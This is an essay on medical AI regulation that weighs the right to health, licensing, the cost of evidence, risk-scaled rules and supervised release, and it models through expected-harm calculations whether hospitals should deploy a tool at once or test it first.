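Prince, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Medical artificial intelligence and the right to health*, use patients' rights to argue against excessive caution. International law recognises a right to the highest attainable standard of health. That standard rises as medicine improves, which is why vaccines, once a new invention, became something governments should provide. Prince and colleagues argue that governments therefore have a duty not to restrict beneficial medical AI unnecessarily, and may have to invest in it. They criticise the EU's AI Act for grading systems by their risks without weighing their benefits.

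Prince and colleagues give the example of a tool that diagnoses narrowing of the spinal canal in a rural area without enough radiologists or spine specialists, where the alternative may be no diagnosis. They would accept slightly worse care in some circumstances if many more people could get it. A rule that compared the tool only with a city specialist could keep the tool out of use and leave rural patients without a diagnosis.

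But they also say that the duty arises only if AI improves care, and they warn that poor care can be worse than none. Someone therefore has to find out whether AI helps or harms. They expect governments to validate individual tools, as they do vaccines, so they are arguing more against needless delay and disproportionate standards than against testing.

Scott Gottlieb warns in *New FDA policies could limit the full value of AI in medicine*, published by the American think tank AEI, that the FDA may automatically treat software as a device that needs approval if it combines complex information from a patient's records. A long approval process for such software could keep useful advice from doctors.

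Delay could eventually create legal risks too. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* explains that a doctor might in principle be liable for not using an accurate tool that would probably have prevented a misdiagnosis. *Beyond Automation* says doctors can err either by adopting a tool too early or by refusing it for too long, but argues that refusal should matter only once the tool is well validated, accessible and part of normal practice. On this view, a duty to use AI depends on the same evidence that supporters of a guarantee requirement want.

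### Doctors carry no guarantee

Hospitals don't give patients a guarantee, at 95% confidence, that the doctor on duty will recognise at least 85% of sepsis cases, so it can seem unfair to demand one for software. Alastair Denniston, who chaired the UK's National Commission on AI, says in *The future regulation of AI in healthcare* that people don't try to live in "absolute safety".

The usual reply is that doctors train for years under supervision, a regulator can take away their licence, and patients can sue them. They may also have to answer for a tool's mistakes. Sánchez cites a report that the body handling negligence claims for the NHS in England has received its first claims in which AI may have been a factor. The General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, has received referrals about doctors who misused AI.

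However, a medical licence is a procedural assurance that doesn't bound a doctor's error rate, and developers could reasonably ask for the same treatment. *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Shachar and Stern, 2025) proposes licensing machine learning systems. A licensing authority would set each system's scope of practice and minimum performance, according to CHLPI, a health-law centre at Harvard. Penn LDI, a health-policy institute, adds that the authority could suspend or revoke a licence. The supervising clinician and hospital would be liable for a system with a restricted licence, and the developer would become liable as the system gained autonomy. Since a licence would require minimum performance, the proposal is still a version of the guarantee requirement.

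There is also good reason to demand more evidence about a model than about one doctor, because a model can repeat the same mistake in hundreds of hospitals on the same day. A doctor who misreads a certain kind of scan harms only their own patients, and a colleague may catch the mistake. The extra evidence is also easier to gather, since a model is far easier to test than a doctor.

The comparison with doctors still matters for choosing the bound. A guaranteed sensitivity of 85% would be excellent if staff alone catch 60% of cases, but might be dangerous if they catch 95% and the alert replaces their checks. Hospitals rarely know what share of cases their staff catch alone, so a fair test would measure the staff as well as the software.

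### Who can afford the evidence

In *Generalization Uncertainty in AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, Coleman (2026) of the Paragon Health Institute, an American think tank, opposes mandatory outside certification. Coleman expects high consulting fees to divide rich health systems from rural ones. *From assistant to collaborator* argues that the compliance burden already effectively limits deployment to large academic centres. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* notes that the NHS has identified 29 compliance steps for introducing AI, 20 of them legally necessary. Digital Watch's *AI in healthcare gains regulatory compass from UK experts* says small developers can't endure long regulatory timelines.

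If regulators exempted small hospitals because testing is expensive, those hospitals' patients would get the least-tested tools. These patients may also differ most from the ones on whom developers tested the tools. Regulators could instead keep the requirement, with governments or vendors paying for several small hospitals to test a tool together.

Coleman's alternative is a voluntary check of each patient's scan, called Digital Similarity Analysis. Before an AI device reads a scan, other software would compare the scan with the data used to train and test the device. If the scan looked unusual, the doctor could avoid the device, treat its answer with less confidence or get a second check. The analysis could catch problems with unfamiliar scanners that a demographic comparison would miss.

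The idea is still a proposal, and a model can misread a scan that passes the similarity check. A model that relies on chest drains to detect collapsed lungs could miss a collapsed lung in an X-ray that the similarity software classed as ordinary. The hospital would still need to know how often the model is wrong about the scans that pass.

### When a certificate misleads

A guarantee might make staff less careful. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026) describes a 2021 experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which physicians read chest X-rays with advice labelled as coming from an AI or a radiologist. Wrong advice could mislead physicians at every level of expertise. The experiment didn't test certificates, but it suggests that qualified readers can't be relied on to catch a certified tool's mistakes.

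Without a required guarantee, buyers could still read too much into ordinary regulatory clearance. Coleman cites a study of 950 FDA-authorised AI devices, 60 of which (6.3%) were later recalled. Devices without clinical validation had more recalls per device. This is modest evidence for validation, although companies that validate their products may also be more careful in other ways.

A specific guarantee should mislead people less than a general seal of approval. If the ward's screen shows that the guarantee covers only adults and expires in June, a nurse has some reason to distrust the software's output for a child who arrives in July. Staff could still miss the notice, so the hospital should also block the software from running on patients outside the guarantee.

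### A decision over 24 months

Numbers make the conflict between delay and caution easier to see. Suppose a hospital is considering using a tool for the next 24 months. A good tool would prevent 10 harms a month, and a bad one would cause 15. Experts think there is a 70% chance that the tool is good, and four months of testing or use would show whether it is.

The hospital could introduce the tool immediately and keep it whatever happens. The expected number of harms prevented, minus those caused, is

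$$0.7 \times 10 \times 24 - 0.3 \times 15 \times 24 = 168 - 108 = 60$$

If it tests for four months and uses only a good tool, patients benefit for the remaining 20 months:

$$0.7 \times 10 \times 20 = 140$$

If it introduces the tool immediately but withdraws a bad one after four months, the result is

$$0.7 \times 10 \times 24 - 0.3 \times 15 \times 4 = 168 - 18 = 150$$

| Policy | 70% chance that the tool is good | 95% chance |
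|---|---|---|
| Use immediately and permanently | 60 | 210 |
| Test for four months first | 140 | 190 |
| Use immediately, withdraw after four months if bad | 150 | 225 |

Testing first and permanent use are equally good when the model has a 90% chance of helping. Testing first is far better at 70% but worse at 95%, because at 95% the hospital gives up four months of likely benefit to avoid an unlikely harm. Immediate use with reliable withdrawal beats testing first whenever the chance is above 60%.

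That advantage depends on the hospital noticing a bad tool and removing it. Let $d$ be the probability that it does both by the end of month four, and assume the tool otherwise stays in use. At a 70% chance that the tool is good, the expected result is $60 + 90d$, which is better than testing first only if $d$ is above 89%. Even if the hospital is certain to remove a bad tool, testing first is better if removal takes longer than about six months, because each extra month before removal adds 4.5 expected harms.

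A detection rate of 89% could be hard to reach. Suppose the wards normally see 400 harms of this kind a month and the hospital knows that figure exactly. A bad tool would add 60 to the 1,600 expected over four months, but chance alone often moves such a total by 40. An alarm with a 5% false-alarm rate would detect the problem only about 44% of the time. The expected result would be about 100, well below the 140 from testing first. If the wards normally saw only 100 harms a month, the alarm would detect the problem about 90% of the time, just enough to break even.

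A silent trial can't show whether staff become careless once they rely on the tool, so a bad tool could pass. The hospital could instead switch the tool on in half its wards, chosen at random, and then use it everywhere or nowhere, depending on the results. If four months are enough to tell, the expected result is 145, five fewer than with full immediate use. But the hospital could compare the two groups of wards to see whether a rise in harm came from the tool or from a winter outbreak. A clear answer might take longer, because only half the patients would be exposed to the tool.

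At 95%, monitoring matters much less, because deploying the tool right away is better than testing it first, even if it is never withdrawn. The case for waiting is therefore stronger for a tool backed only by a vendor's figures than for one that has already done well in a large trial on similar patients.

### Scaling the requirement to the risk

Most middle positions begin by asking for more evidence where a mistake would do more harm. Allen and colleagues calculate a tool's risk as

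$$\text{risk} = \text{probability of harm} \times \text{severity} \times \text{uncertainty}$$

Hospitals could introduce a low-risk tool with monitoring alone. A riskier tool would need approval from a research ethics committee, human oversight and a comparative study. An experimental tool would start with small early studies.

The principle is sensible, but the details need work. Allen and colleagues define uncertainty as 1 divided by confidence, and they use the same formula for benefits. Read literally, the formula doubles a benefit's expected value when confidence in it is halved, so a vendor with weaker evidence would get a better score. Multiplying benefits by confidence would fix this. They also suggest that hospitals could introduce image-analysis tools with regular monitoring and audits. That seems too lenient for a tool that might miss cancers, especially since the performance of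 chest X-ray models has varied so much between hospitals.

Grading a tool should take into account whether anyone can check its output, as well as severity and autonomy. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA may put measurement functions in a higher risk category for this reason. A doctor can look at a highlighted nodule, but can't easily verify a number that software calculated from a raw signal.

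Sellers also shouldn't be the only ones grading the risk of their products. According to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, many British AI products are on the market because their makers declared them to be in the lowest risk class. Software that only transcribes or summarises consultations may not count as a medical device. England's health-safety investigator, HSSIB, has opened an investigation into such software and says in *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations* (2026) that the software's safety implications are not fully understood. A summary that omits an allergy could kill a patient even if the software makes no diagnosis.

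### Supervised release

Another compromise is to let patients benefit early while people check the tool's work. The UK's staged authorisation takes this approach, and the FDA has raised a similar idea by asking about accepting more uncertainty before sale. For Consent-GPT, Allen and colleagues would have staff evaluate every conversation at first, and later only those flagged by the software, a clinician or the patient. The hospital should also keep checking a random sample, because the most dangerous conversations may be ones that nobody flags, where the chatbot's answers sound confident but are wrong and the patient is satisfied with them.

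The Cicero Institute's *AI Medical Services Act Model Bill* (2026), a draft law for American states, also favours supervised practice and compares AI with nurse practitioners and physician assistants. But it would require a supermajority vote for any rule that restricts what AI may do. This requirement is meant to stop doctors from protecting their own jobs, which is a legitimate concern. It is risky, as the 24-month example shows, because early release is valuable only if regulators can reverse it quickly, and a supermajority rule could make that harder.

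### Local evidence for the gravest uses

Regulators could instead require a full local guarantee only where a tool acts alone or where nobody is likely to correct a fatal error. Penn LDI reports that Alon Bergman, Zeke Emanuel and Bob Wachter consider licensing particularly important for systems that plan and carry out tasks without supervision. Other tools would need only the minimum test and monitoring. This would reserve scarce specialist time for the decisions that most need it.

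The most serious errors may also be the rarest, so a hospital would probably need hard limits and pooled results as well as its own test. A tool's category also depends on how staff use it. If staff at the San Francisco hospital began using its breast-cancer score for more than ordering the queue, the hospital should make a new decision, even if the software stayed the same.

### Disagreements that evidence can settle

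Much of the dispute is about facts. Two people with the same values could choose different policies because one thinks 95% of new tools are good and the other thinks 70% are. Nobody has a reliable figure for this share, but hospitals could produce one by publishing the results of every local test, including failures. They could also record how long it takes to withdraw a bad tool. Researchers could test whether certificates make doctors careless by showing them the same wrong advice with and without a certificate.

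Better data would not settle how to compare a harm a tool causes with one it fails to prevent. In the example with a 70% chance, immediate use prevents an expected 28 harms and causes an expected 18 in the first four months. The table weights these equally, so immediate use has an advantage of ten. Anyone who thinks causing a harm is at least 1.6 times as bad as failing to prevent one should prefer to test first.

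People also disagree about who should bear the risk. Prince and colleagues would accept slightly lower quality in return for wider access. The MHRA reports that members of the public who spoke to the UK Commission's researchers did not want AI to worsen care for any group. These views are compatible in a village that had no specialist, where even a mediocre tool may improve care, but they conflict when a hospital replaces a specialist with a cheaper tool and uses the savings to treat other people.

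Early patients take risks that produce evidence for later patients, so they have a good claim to close supervision and to compensation if the tool injures them. The UK Commission wants health departments to ensure that patients can get redress when care falls below a reasonable standard, according to HTN. That would shift some of the burden of early use from patients to the organisations that chose it.
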